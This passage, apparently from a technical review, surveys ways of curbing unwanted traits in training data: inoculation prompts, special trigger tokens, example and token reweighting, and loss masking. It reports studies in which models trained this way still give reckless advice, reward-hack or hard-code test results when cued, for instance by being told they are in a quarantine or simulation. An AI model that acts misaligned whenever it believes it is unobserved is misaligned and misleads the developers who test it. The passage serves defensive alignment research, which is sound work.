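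Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured this more systematically in a model trained on answers in capitalised French and inoculated against the capitals. On a scale from 0 to 100, capitalisation scored 11.5 under a standard assistant prompt but averaged 31.1 over six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for it. Some of these resembled the inoculation prompt, and others explicitly ruled out capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also cite experiments in which harmless prompts resembling the inoculation prompt brought back emergent misalignment, even though standard tests had suggested it was gone. A developer who tests only with the usual assistant prompt could easily miss these failures.

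In preliminary experiments on code and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation also became less effective with more training steps. They suggest that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the request.

Neither founding paper tested reinforcement learning. If the prompt asks for the flaw while the model writes its own answers, the model may cheat more often and earn more reward for cheating. Wichers and colleagues propose collecting answers under the ordinary prompt and adding the request only when updating the model. Both founding papers cite concurrent work that applied a related method to reinforcement learning and reduced exploitation of faulty rewards. Bhalla and colleagues compared several interventions in preference training and found that inoculation reduced deliberately planted traits. The evidence is still much stronger for supervised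 fine-tuning.

### The effect of any fixed prompt

Part of the benefit may come from training with a fixed prompt and testing without it, whatever the prompt says. Suppose every training example begins with the same sentence about Venus. The model could learn to apply what it was taught only when that sentence is present. A test without the sentence would then show less of the flaw, but also less of everything else the model was supposed to learn.

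Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite experiments showing that fixed training prompts can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. Irrelevant prompts partly or completely suppressed traits in some of these experiments but not in others. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too.

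The founding papers tested whether a mismatch between training and testing could explain their results. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, worked much less well than requests to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt did not prevent misalignment. The mismatch therefore can't explain all of their results, but how much it explains seems to vary between datasets. Developers who try the method should include an irrelevant prompt of similar length as a control and measure the wanted trait under several test prompts.

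### Different prompts for clean examples

When every example carries the inoculation prompt, the model gets no training on good behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced stratified inoculation prompting in September 2026 to address this. The developer picks a few examples that are almost certainly free of the flaw and gives them varied prompts that do not ask for it. The other examples all get the inoculation prompt.

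In the main experiments, each dataset had about 5,000 examples, 250 (5%) of them clean. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. For the model trained on financial advice, the inoculation prompt was "You give reckless financial advice." The clean examples had four kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", unrelated facts such as how long honey keeps, requests for careful advice, and an explicit instruction not to follow the inoculation prompt.

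The table shows how strong the unwanted trait is under a standard assistant prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for models trained on clean versions of all 5,000 examples, which a developer with this problem would not have.

| Unwanted trait | Ordinary training | Inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All examples clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
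| Capital letters | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Poetic style | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

Standard inoculation worked well against the two stylistic traits but left most of the harmful advice in place. Stratified inoculation did better on all six traits. It also reduced emergent misalignment further, from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, from 29.3% to 10.6% for medical advice, and from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports advice.

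The stratified version also preserved most wanted traits better than standard inoculation did. The score for answering in French rose from 52.9 to 71.2. The exception was financial terminology, where the score fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

Repeating the clean examples more often explains only part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often under the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with standard inoculation but worse than with varied prompts.

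They also tried deletion, by training only on the 250 clean examples. A single pass kept the unwanted trait about as low across varied prompts as stratified inoculation did, but the models learned much less of the wanted trait. Repeating the 250 examples for as many steps as the full training run brought the wanted trait to 91% of the level reached with 5,000 clean examples, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. The unwanted trait was then lower than with stratified inoculation, but 287 of 600 answers in the financial case were too garbled to score. Where repetition doesn't damage the model like this, deleting the flawed examples and reusing the clean ones is a serious alternative.

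### Restricting the trigger

Under stratified inoculation, prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt still bring out some of the flaw. For all three kinds of harmful advice, the riskiest prompts that didn't ask for it, such as "You give thorough financial advice," had the same structure as the inoculation prompt. Direct requests varied in effect. The inoculation prompt produced a capitalisation score of 90.6, while other requests for capitals averaged 14.0.

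Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to weaken the trigger by replacing up to half of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The flaw then appeared less often under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the number replaced, but much of it remained.

Researchers also tried adding a password to the inoculation prompt and training on clean answers for examples where the password was wrong or missing. This largely confined the flaw to prompts with the right password. A company could strip that password from users' requests before they reach the model. Other methods use a learned token for a similar purpose. None of these tests included an automated search for jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the password protection would withstand a determined attacker.

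### When flawed examples pass as clean

In these experiments, Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which examples were clean because they had written a clean and a flawed answer to each prompt. They swapped some of the answers to imitate a developer's mistakes. The figures are averages over the six traits and over prompts that don't ask for the flaw.

| Share of answers swapped | Flawed answers treated as clean | Clean answers treated as flawed |
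|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Adding the inoculation prompt to clean answers did no harm by this measure, but treating flawed answers as clean did a lot, because it teaches the model to give flawed answers to ordinary prompts. At an error rate of 5%, only about a dozen of the 250 examples treated as clean were flawed, though repetition raised that number to 60.

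A real classifier could easily do worse. If 250 of 5,000 examples are clean, a classifier that recognises 90% of them but also passes 5% of the flawed ones would select 225 clean examples and about 238 flawed ones, so roughly half of its selection would be wrong. Its mistakes would probably be less random than these swaps, too. The developer should therefore accept only the examples that the classifier is most confident about, even if few remain. In a test with 50 clean examples, repeating them still reduced the flaw substantially.

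## Special tokens that confine harmful knowledge or behaviour

Anyone can type an inoculation prompt written in plain English, and some users will type something close to it by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that even prompts with the opposite meaning could bring back broad misalignment if they were similar in form to the inoculation prompt. An educational context doesn't fully protect a model either, since GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

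According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that brought back the most of the suppressed behaviour had activations closest to the inoculation prompt's. This closeness predicted a prompt's effect better than measures based on the text alone, so a developer can't block such prompts just by comparing their wording with the inoculation prompt's.

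One solution is a label that users cannot enter, such as an extra token that no typed text produces. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this in a pilot, using a reserved token as the password in an English inoculation prompt. The unwanted poetic style scored 74.4 out of 100 when the prompt included the token, and at most 17.3 in the versions they tested without it. The style scored only 20.0 when the token appeared with an ordinary assistant prompt, so the English words still mattered. The pilot covered one trait and one training run.

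Three methods from 2026 rely more heavily on the token itself. They differ mainly in how the token gets its meaning.

### Marking hazardous sentences

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) present Token Inoculation, a two-stage method intended to make a model refuse hazardous biology questions but still answer ordinary virology questions.

The first is continued pretraining, which means more next-token training for a finished model. Lee and colleagues used 5,000 documents from a collection of biology texts related to biological hazards, along with 10,000 general documents. They put the special token in front of each biology sentence that scored above a hazard threshold. To compute the score, they collected sentences with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and sentences with clinical terms such as "patient", and compared their embeddings:

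hazard direction = average embedding of laboratory sentences − average embedding of clinical sentences

hazard score = cosine of the angle between a sentence's embedding and the hazard direction

A threshold of 0.15 marked 40.5% of the sentences. The flag is crude. In a sample document from the paper, one marked sentence only explains which immune cells control Epstein-Barr virus infection, so the token stands for a certain kind of molecular biology as much as for danger.

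The second stage is fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the hazardous material, each followed by the token and then its answer. The data also include 500 of these questions without the token, each followed by a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples help preserve the model's general abilities. The training program ignores the loss on the token, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. When the model is in use, the company's server leaves the token out, and the model should refuse questions about the hazardous material.

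### The WMDP benchmark

Lee and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The full set, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote them based on scenarios of how a model could help an attacker, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

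A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and the specialists removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed for a weapon.

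The argument about low scores holds only if the model answers the questions. Guessing would give 25%, but Lee and colleagues count refusals as wrong, so a model that could answer every question correctly but always refused would score zero. Their results on WMDP therefore describe the model's outputs and don't show how much knowledge it contains.

### Selective refusal

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The last column averages biology, virology and non-scientific subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. RMU is an unlearning method, which alters a model's parameters so that it can no longer produce the hazardous material.

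| Training | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusal training alone used the same kinds of refusals and ordinary examples, but no hazardous answers under the token. It suppressed hazardous answers the most, but the model also lost much of its accuracy on harmless questions.

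Lee and colleagues measure both goals relative to the original model:

safety = 1 − (WMDP accuracy after training / WMDP accuracy before)

utility = virology accuracy after training / virology accuracy before

They combine the two as an F1 score, with safety and utility in place of precision and recall.

Token Inoculation scored 0.77 for safety and 0.90 for utility, for a combined score of 0.83. It had the highest combined score on all five models tested. Its WMDP accuracy ranged from 17.4% to 30.2% across those models, although the paper's abstract gives a figure near 18% for all of them. The size of its advantage over refusal training is uncertain. On the 14-billion-parameter model, refusal training had an average combined score of 0.421 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.353, but a separate comparison in the same paper gives it 0.642.

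Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the virology questions. Refusal training alone refused 94.7% and 48.2%, and the original model refused none of the virology questions. Token Inoculation is therefore more selective than refusal training alone, but it would still refuse almost a third of these virology questions if a student asked them.

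The model trained with RMU rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, which can still contain dangerous details. At least one of three judge models found such details in 13.8% of its answers to the hazardous questions, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 3.5% for refusal training alone. A developer who cared only about safety would therefore choose refusal training. These figures come from a single run of each method.

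### Does knowing the answer make refusals more precise?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained on both the answer and the refusal can base its refusals on the answer a question calls for. A model trained only on refusals has less information to base them on, so it may refuse any question on a similar topic.

They tested this by changing how many of the answers under the token were correct, from 30% to 100%, while keeping the other data the same. They then measured how selectively each model refused:

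selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. Using the refusal rates above for written answers, this formula gives about 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training alone.

Over 24 runs, models that answered more hazardous questions correctly under the token also refused more selectively, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean exactly the same order). This evidence is weaker than a randomised test might suggest, because Lee and colleagues randomised the share of correct training answers, but the correlation uses the accuracy each model reached, which also varies for other reasons. In a version with longer answers, the correlation was 0.68 with the accuracy reached and 0.52 with the share they had set. Training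 on wrong answers could also confuse a model in ways that have little to do with its hazardous knowledge.

The first-stage marks mainly strengthen refusal. Without them, WMDP accuracy fell only to 36.9%, though virology accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.4% compared with 48.2%.

### Teaching a token's meaning with synthetic documents

Token Inoculation needs a collection of hazardous text to mark. For bad behaviour such as reckless advice, a developer may not know in advance which examples will cause problems. A new token also has no meaning to the model at first, and irrelevant prompts inoculate poorly. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore explained the token to a model before training it on the bad examples. The neologism, or invented word, is a token that stands for a quarantine mode.

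The generated documents describe AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode and normally outside it. In one document, a user has jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI in quarantine mode recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher explains in a note that the AI deliberately played down a possible heart attack, and that it would send the user to emergency care outside this mode.

For their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of these documents and the same amount of ordinary pretraining text, then taught it to hold conversations using 200,000 examples that never mentioned the quarantine token. Finally, they fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode. In some versions, the answers also had a harmless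 style, such as German or Shakespearean English, which the model was supposed to keep.

When the test prompt didn't include the token, the model gave risky advice at an average rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without the special midtraining. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rate fell from 0.41 to 0.17. The harmless styles carried over to ordinary prompts. Documents about deception or malicious users helped even though the later training data contained only risky advice, so a developer may not need to predict the exact flaw.

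The content of the documents explains only part of the effect. Control documents described harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking, or said that the token changed nothing. Training on them still reduced misalignment by about 9 percentage points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 points, respectively, for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the broader improvement may therefore come from training the model under any distinctive token and testing it without one.

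### Where midtraining falls short

Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no extra documents, reduced risky advice more than O'Brien and colleagues' method did, preserved two of the four styles better, and did about as well on the broader tests. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method is not a replacement for inoculation prompting.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. With 10 million tokens of documents, midtraining had little effect. It worked best with 300 million, but with 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice rose from 0.26 to 0.38. One possible reason is that models learn conditions and negations poorly from documents, so after enough examples they retain the bad behaviour better than the rule that confines it. The settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work reliably at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, they reduced broader misalignment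 but had no notable effect on risky advice.

Preventing users from typing the token did not stop them from reaching the behaviour, either. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model in ordinary English that it was in a quarantine, sandbox or simulation, misalignment rose. The strongest of these cues raised the rate of risky advice from 0.21 to 0.51 and the broader misalignment rate from 0.17 to 0.37. The same cues had almost no effect before the model was trained on risky advice. The documents explained the token in English, so the model may have linked the bad behaviour to the ideas in that explanation as well as to the token.

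The method did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, where a judge model rewarded dangerous advice. When the documents covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment outside quarantine mode stayed low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, adding such instructions to ordinary test questions brought back some of the misalignment. Inoculation prompting barely had this problem.

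### Learning the token without changing the model

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, give the token its meaning without using documents. A model stores two lists of numbers for each token, one for reading it and one for producing it. Africa and Holmes create these lists for the new token, starting from the values for the word "thing", and train only them, keeping the model's existing parameters fixed.

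For each task they use about 1,000 requests, each with one answer that has the unwanted trait and one that doesn't. The training questions ask, for example, whether an answer contains the token's quality, or which of two answers contains more of it. The loss is:

loss = −average log *p*(correct reply) + 0.1 × penalty

penalty = max(0, *L*₁ − *m*)² + max(0, *L*₂ − *m*)²

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, and *m* is the median length for existing tokens. The penalty keeps the new token's vectors from becoming unusually long.

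They then fine-tune the model on the flawed examples, with the token as the entire system prompt. They pair clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, as in stratified inoculation. Before deployment, they remove the token's two lists so that no typed text can produce it.

Africa and Holmes tested models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on reckless advice. The wanted trait was including a sentence of historical background in the answer. The trigger rate is the share of answers to general questions that are misaligned when a user types the English inoculation prompt or a close variant.

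| Model and type of advice | Trigger rate, English prompt | Trigger rate, new token | Wanted trait, English prompt | Wanted trait, new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 32.1% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemma, sports | 19.5% | 5.6% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| OLMo, sports | 12.2% | 1.0% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.4% | 6.5% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| OLMo, medical | 3.2% | 0.7% | 54.7% | 14.8% |

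The models in the English columns were trained with stratified inoculation. When Qwen was trained with the English prompt and the same larger set of clean examples that the token models received, the prompt still triggered misalignment in 27.9% of its answers on the sports task, so the extra data can't explain the difference between the English prompt and the new token. The token mainly protects against typed triggers, since reckless advice was about as common with either label when there was no trigger.

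The large loss on OLMo's medical task probably happened because the token absorbed some of the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. More clean data helped on some tasks but not all.

### Failures on sycophancy and harassment

The method failed on two other tasks. After training on conversations in which the assistant always agrees with the user, Qwen endorsed wrong answers 27.4% of the time under an ordinary prompt, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% after inoculation with the English prompt. On OLMo, the new token did slightly worse than no inoculation. Typed text could not reproduce the token's effect on activations here either, but the models had learned to agree with users even when the token was absent, so removing it can't prevent the behaviour.

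A secret token doesn't help when a direct request already produces the behaviour, as it did for harassment. The English inoculation prompt asked for a mean reply, and the original Qwen and OLMo models already followed that request. When given the same request after training, Qwen had a harassment score of 50.0 out of 100 if it was trained with the new token, and 25.4 if it was trained with the English prompt.

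The method also reduced exploitation of flawed scoring rules, and it made two of three models much less likely to hard-code test results on request. But Qwen's rate of hard-coding under ordinary prompts ranged from 4.4% to 13.7% across four tokens trained in the same way, and Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to choose the best token in advance.

### Hiding a behaviour or deleting it

A behaviour is hidden if some input can still make the model produce it, and deleted if the model has lost the ability. A test that leaves out that input gives the same result in both cases.

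Africa and Holmes found that their method hides the behaviour. When they put the token's numbers back into the finished model, it gave reckless advice again. They also compared activations under the token with those under about 1,040 typed prompts. On the sports and finance tasks, no typed prompt came close to matching the token's activations. On the sports task, typed prompts moved Qwen's activations at most 31% as far in the token's direction as the token did, but moved Gemma's up to 77% as far.

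Training the token matters for this separation. Without that training, the token kept the values for an ordinary word, and typing that word brought the behaviour back in two of the three models. Training the English prompt on the same pairs of answers generally made that prompt a stronger trigger.

Blocking one way of eliciting the behaviour still leaves others. An automated search that used the models' parameters found prompts that restored much of the reckless advice in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. These prompts' activations were still far from the token's. The prompts worked because the models could still give bad advice when asked for it in other ways. Africa and Holmes expect an ordinary input filter to catch such prompts, since they were either garbled or open requests for bad advice.

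Token Inoculation hides knowledge in the same sense. When the server supplied the token, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's 79.2%. Users who typed the token themselves got more refusals, probably because fine-tuning had linked the token to hazardous answers only when it came directly before the answer. But typing it also made the model refuse more harmless questions, and Llama 3.1 refused almost everything.

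Training can also hide behaviour without a special token. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The models passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues related to code.

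Hiding knowledge can be useful if some people need it. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that a company could give the public a model without hazardous knowledge and approved virologists or security professionals an unrestricted one. The company could serve both groups with a single model by supplying a special token only for approved users. It would have to protect both the token and the model's parameters, because anyone who obtained both could restore what the training had hidden. Gradient routing, which confines harmful learning to parameters that the developer later removes, avoids this risk to the extent that it deletes the behaviour. However, in the comparison by Africa and Holmes, it also removed more of the wanted trait from Qwen and Gemma.

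## Giving training examples more or less weight

The methods so far attach something to flawed text: a tag, a prompt or a special token. A developer can also leave the text as it is and change how much it counts in training. The training program then minimises a weighted loss:

weighted loss = (*w*₁ × loss₁ + *w*₂ × loss₂ + … + *w*_n × loss_n) / *n*

A weight of 0 deletes an example, a weight of 2 duplicates it, and a weight between 0 and 1 reduces its influence. Developers often get the same result by changing how often they sample an example, because drawing it twice as often is equivalent, on average, to doubling its weight.

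### Where the weights come from

Some weights depend on the source. Olmo 3, for example, repeated better documents more often. Other weights depend on a score, as in the reward-weighted pretraining that Korbak and colleagues tested, or on an estimate of how much the example influenced an unwanted behaviour. A developer can also give more weight to a rare group, or vary the weight with the surrounding text or the intended use.

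An example whose label may be wrong can be weighted by the probability that the label is right. An annotator marked the polite comment as abusive, but a model gave it a 0.93 probability of being harmless, so it could get a weight of 0.07, which would nearly remove it. An ambiguous comment might keep half its influence. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) mentions a related method for crowdsourced labels, which alternates between estimating how reliable each worker is and training a classifier with a weighted loss. Such weights can wrongly reduce the influence of unusual but correct examples, such as text in an under-represented dialect.

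### Balancing a misleading cue

Suppose a developer trains a toxicity classifier on 1,000 passages. In 950 of them, the toxic passages have many capital letters and the harmless ones have few. The other 50, such as a harmless newspaper headline in capitals, break this pattern. A classifier that only counts capitals would be right on 95% of these passages.

If the developer gives each of the 50 passages a weight of 19, both groups have a total weight of 950. Counting capitals now gets only half of the weighted examples right, so the classifier has a reason to learn something else. But the 50 passages contain no more information than before. The effective sample size measures the cost:

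effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

For 950 passages with weight 1 and 50 with weight 19, the effective sample size is 1,900² / (950 × 1² + 50 × 19²) = 3,610,000 / 19,000 = 190. An average over the weighted passages is about as unreliable as an average over 190 equally weighted ones. Its variance, which measures how much the result would change with a different sample of passages, is about 5.3 times (1,000 / 190) as high as without weighting.

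Overfitting also becomes more likely. One wrong label among the 50 does as much damage as 19 wrong labels in the larger group. A large model may memorise the 50 passages instead of learning that capitals don't matter, and then make the old mistake on new headlines.

### Choosing the size of the weight

Importance weighting is the standard way to calculate such weights:

*w* = share of such examples in the target data / share in the training data

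For a target with equal groups, the weights are 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 and 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53, the same ratio of 19 to 1. With unlimited data, these weights would give the lowest average loss on the target. They usually give the small group too much weight when data is limited, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*.

They derive the best weights for a linear model of two groups whose outcomes differ by a constant gap. Let *t* be the small group's share of the target data and *s* its share of the training data. Its best share of the total weight is approximately:

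(*t* + η*s*) / (1 + η)

η = noise variance × (features + 1) / (examples × gap² × *s*(1 − *s*))

With 1,000 examples, 20 features, a noise variance of 1 and a gap of 1, the small group should have 36% of the total weight instead of 50%. Each of its examples then gets a weight of about 11 instead of 19, which raises the effective sample size to about 330. With 100,000 examples, the best weight is almost 19.

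Neural networks have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues learn the weights from data. They hold back some examples for validation, weight those to match the target, and search for the training weights that produce the lowest validation loss. The validation examples can't also be used for training. When they retrained only the last layer of image and text models, the learned weights generally improved both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group. The method helped most when the dataset or the small group was very small. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm that adjusts the weights while the model trains.

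A developer with a different goal may need a larger weight. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, also study retraining the last layer, but they want to minimise the error rate of whichever class does worse. In their simplified model, if *r* is the ratio of the class sizes, *s* the rare class's share and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples, the best weight is:

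*r* + (*r* − 1) × δ / (2*s* − δ)

With 20 features and a rare class that makes up 50 of 1,000 examples, this gives a weight of 23.5. With 100 features or more, no weight makes the two error rates equal. So for the same proportions, the best weight may be 11 if the developer cares about the average, or 23.5 if the developer cares about the worst-off class.

A simpler solution is to discard 900 of the 950 common examples, which leaves two equal groups but only 100 examples in total. Stromberg and colleagues found that the best weighting gave lower error than discarding, especially when data were scarce.

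### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights take no account of how hard each group is to learn. Group-robust training instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. In the version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) present in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the program keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

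1. Measure the loss on examples from a group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to one.
3. Update the model, using the group's new weight.

They tested this on three datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the second sentence usually contradicts the first when words such as "never" appear. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

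| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed group weights | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group-robust training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, the fixed weights apparently gave the rarest group too much weight and the other groups too little.

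These results depend on regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. With standard settings, the ordinary and group-robust CelebA models both classified nearly every training image correctly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. Group-robust training had little to improve because every group's training loss was close to zero. A strong penalty on large parameters raised the group-robust model's score to 86.7%, while the ordinary model's fell to 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

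The method also needs a group label for every training example. A developer who hasn't noticed that capitals are misleading won't have labelled the passages that break the pattern.

### When weights lose their effect

Fixed weights also tend to lose their effect during training when a network can fit all its data. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish 5,000 images of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the networks trained with most of these weightings were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

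A network that already classifies every training image correctly doesn't have to get some images wrong to get others right. Further training makes it more confident, and the examples closest to the boundary between the classes increasingly determine its position. Earlier researchers had proved that in simple linear networks, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, however the examples are weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended this theory to explain the new findings.

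Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common regularisation method, did not. Removing images of one class also had a lasting effect on the predictions, which weighting could not reverse. In a network trained this long, giving an example a tiny weight is therefore very different from deleting it, because an example with a weight of 1/256, unlike one with a weight of zero, can still help determine the boundary.

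Newer tests have mostly given similar results. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and also found an early effect that faded. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but couldn't tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With weighting, it improved on all four at a similar rate and could tell both pairs apart by about step 70.

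The paper's simplified model reproduces this pattern. If the common classes are *R* times larger, the model takes about √*R* times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones, or 3.2 times for *R* = 10. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the times equal. Weighting doesn't change the final predictions, so it helps only if training stops before the end.

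Long training can also make weighting harmful. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing models to classify celebrity photographs and online comments. When they gave the smaller class more weight, accuracy on the worst group collapsed as training continued, which they attribute to overfitting. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on the celebrity photographs. But on Waterbirds, where the few land birds photographed over water belong to the larger class, discarding removed most of them and accuracy on the worst group fell.

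All of these tests used classifiers. A language model usually trains on most pretraining documents only a few times and can't predict every next word, so its losses stay well above zero. Example weights should therefore keep more of their effect in pretraining. They are more likely to lose it when a developer fine-tunes a large model with many passes over a few thousand examples, so the developer should check performance on the worst group throughout training.

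### Masking the loss on harmful tokens

Weights can also apply to single tokens. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) set the weight of harmful tokens to zero but leave them in the text:

loss = −(*m*₁ ln *p*₁ + *m*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

This is the usual loss, except that *m* is 0 for a harmful token and 1 for any other. Suppose a forum post contains a racist insult, and the next person replies that the remark was racist. Training doesn't make the insult more likely, but it does train the model to predict the reply, which requires using the insult as context. Deleting the insult would leave the reply without the remark it responds to.

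Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B during its last 4 billion tokens of pretraining. They replaced some of the documents with about 212 million tokens from Reddit threads that had failed a toxicity filter. They scored each sentence with a classifier and ignored the loss on sentences scored as definitely or possibly toxic. In a second version, they trained the model to give definitely toxic tokens a lower probability, using −ln(1 − *p*) as the loss on a token with probability *p*.

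Compared with a model trained normally on the same threads, both versions produced less toxic text, and linear probes detected toxic comments better in them. The original model produced the least toxic text, but probes detected toxic comments worst in it. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve detection, so the toxic sentences seem to have been necessary. The second version became slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because penalising toxic sentences also discouraged the ordinary style around them.

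In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used question-and-answer profiles of invented authors. They fine-tuned the model on the answers and treated the invented authors' names as the harmful tokens.

| Treatment of the names | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Loss masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
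| Probability lowered | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The models had learned many of the facts and mostly replaced the names with "he" or "she". A developer might want this result for private or copyrighted material, where the exact words are the problem. For hazardous knowledge, this result is a concern, because a model could learn a dangerous procedure from the unmasked words around a masked ingredient. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore also describes a stricter version, which replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder. The model can't learn anything from the token itself, but the remaining text is less coherent.

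Masking is most useful when harmless text responds to the harmful part. In a historian's article about the 1912 pamphlet, the developer could mask the quotations and train on the commentary. The pamphlet itself has no commentary, so masking its harmful text would leave little to learn from. Wang and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Any toxic sentence the classifier misses also still gets full weight.

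### Reweighting after a filter

Weights can also repair some of the damage from deletion. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described filtering violent and sexual images from the training data of the company's image generator. The filters also removed more images of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the remaining captions, and "man" only 6%. A model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

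OpenAI illustrates its reweighting with a set of images, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images, two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Giving each remaining dog image a weight of 2 restores the balance.

To avoid choosing categories by hand, the company trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of each remaining image was:

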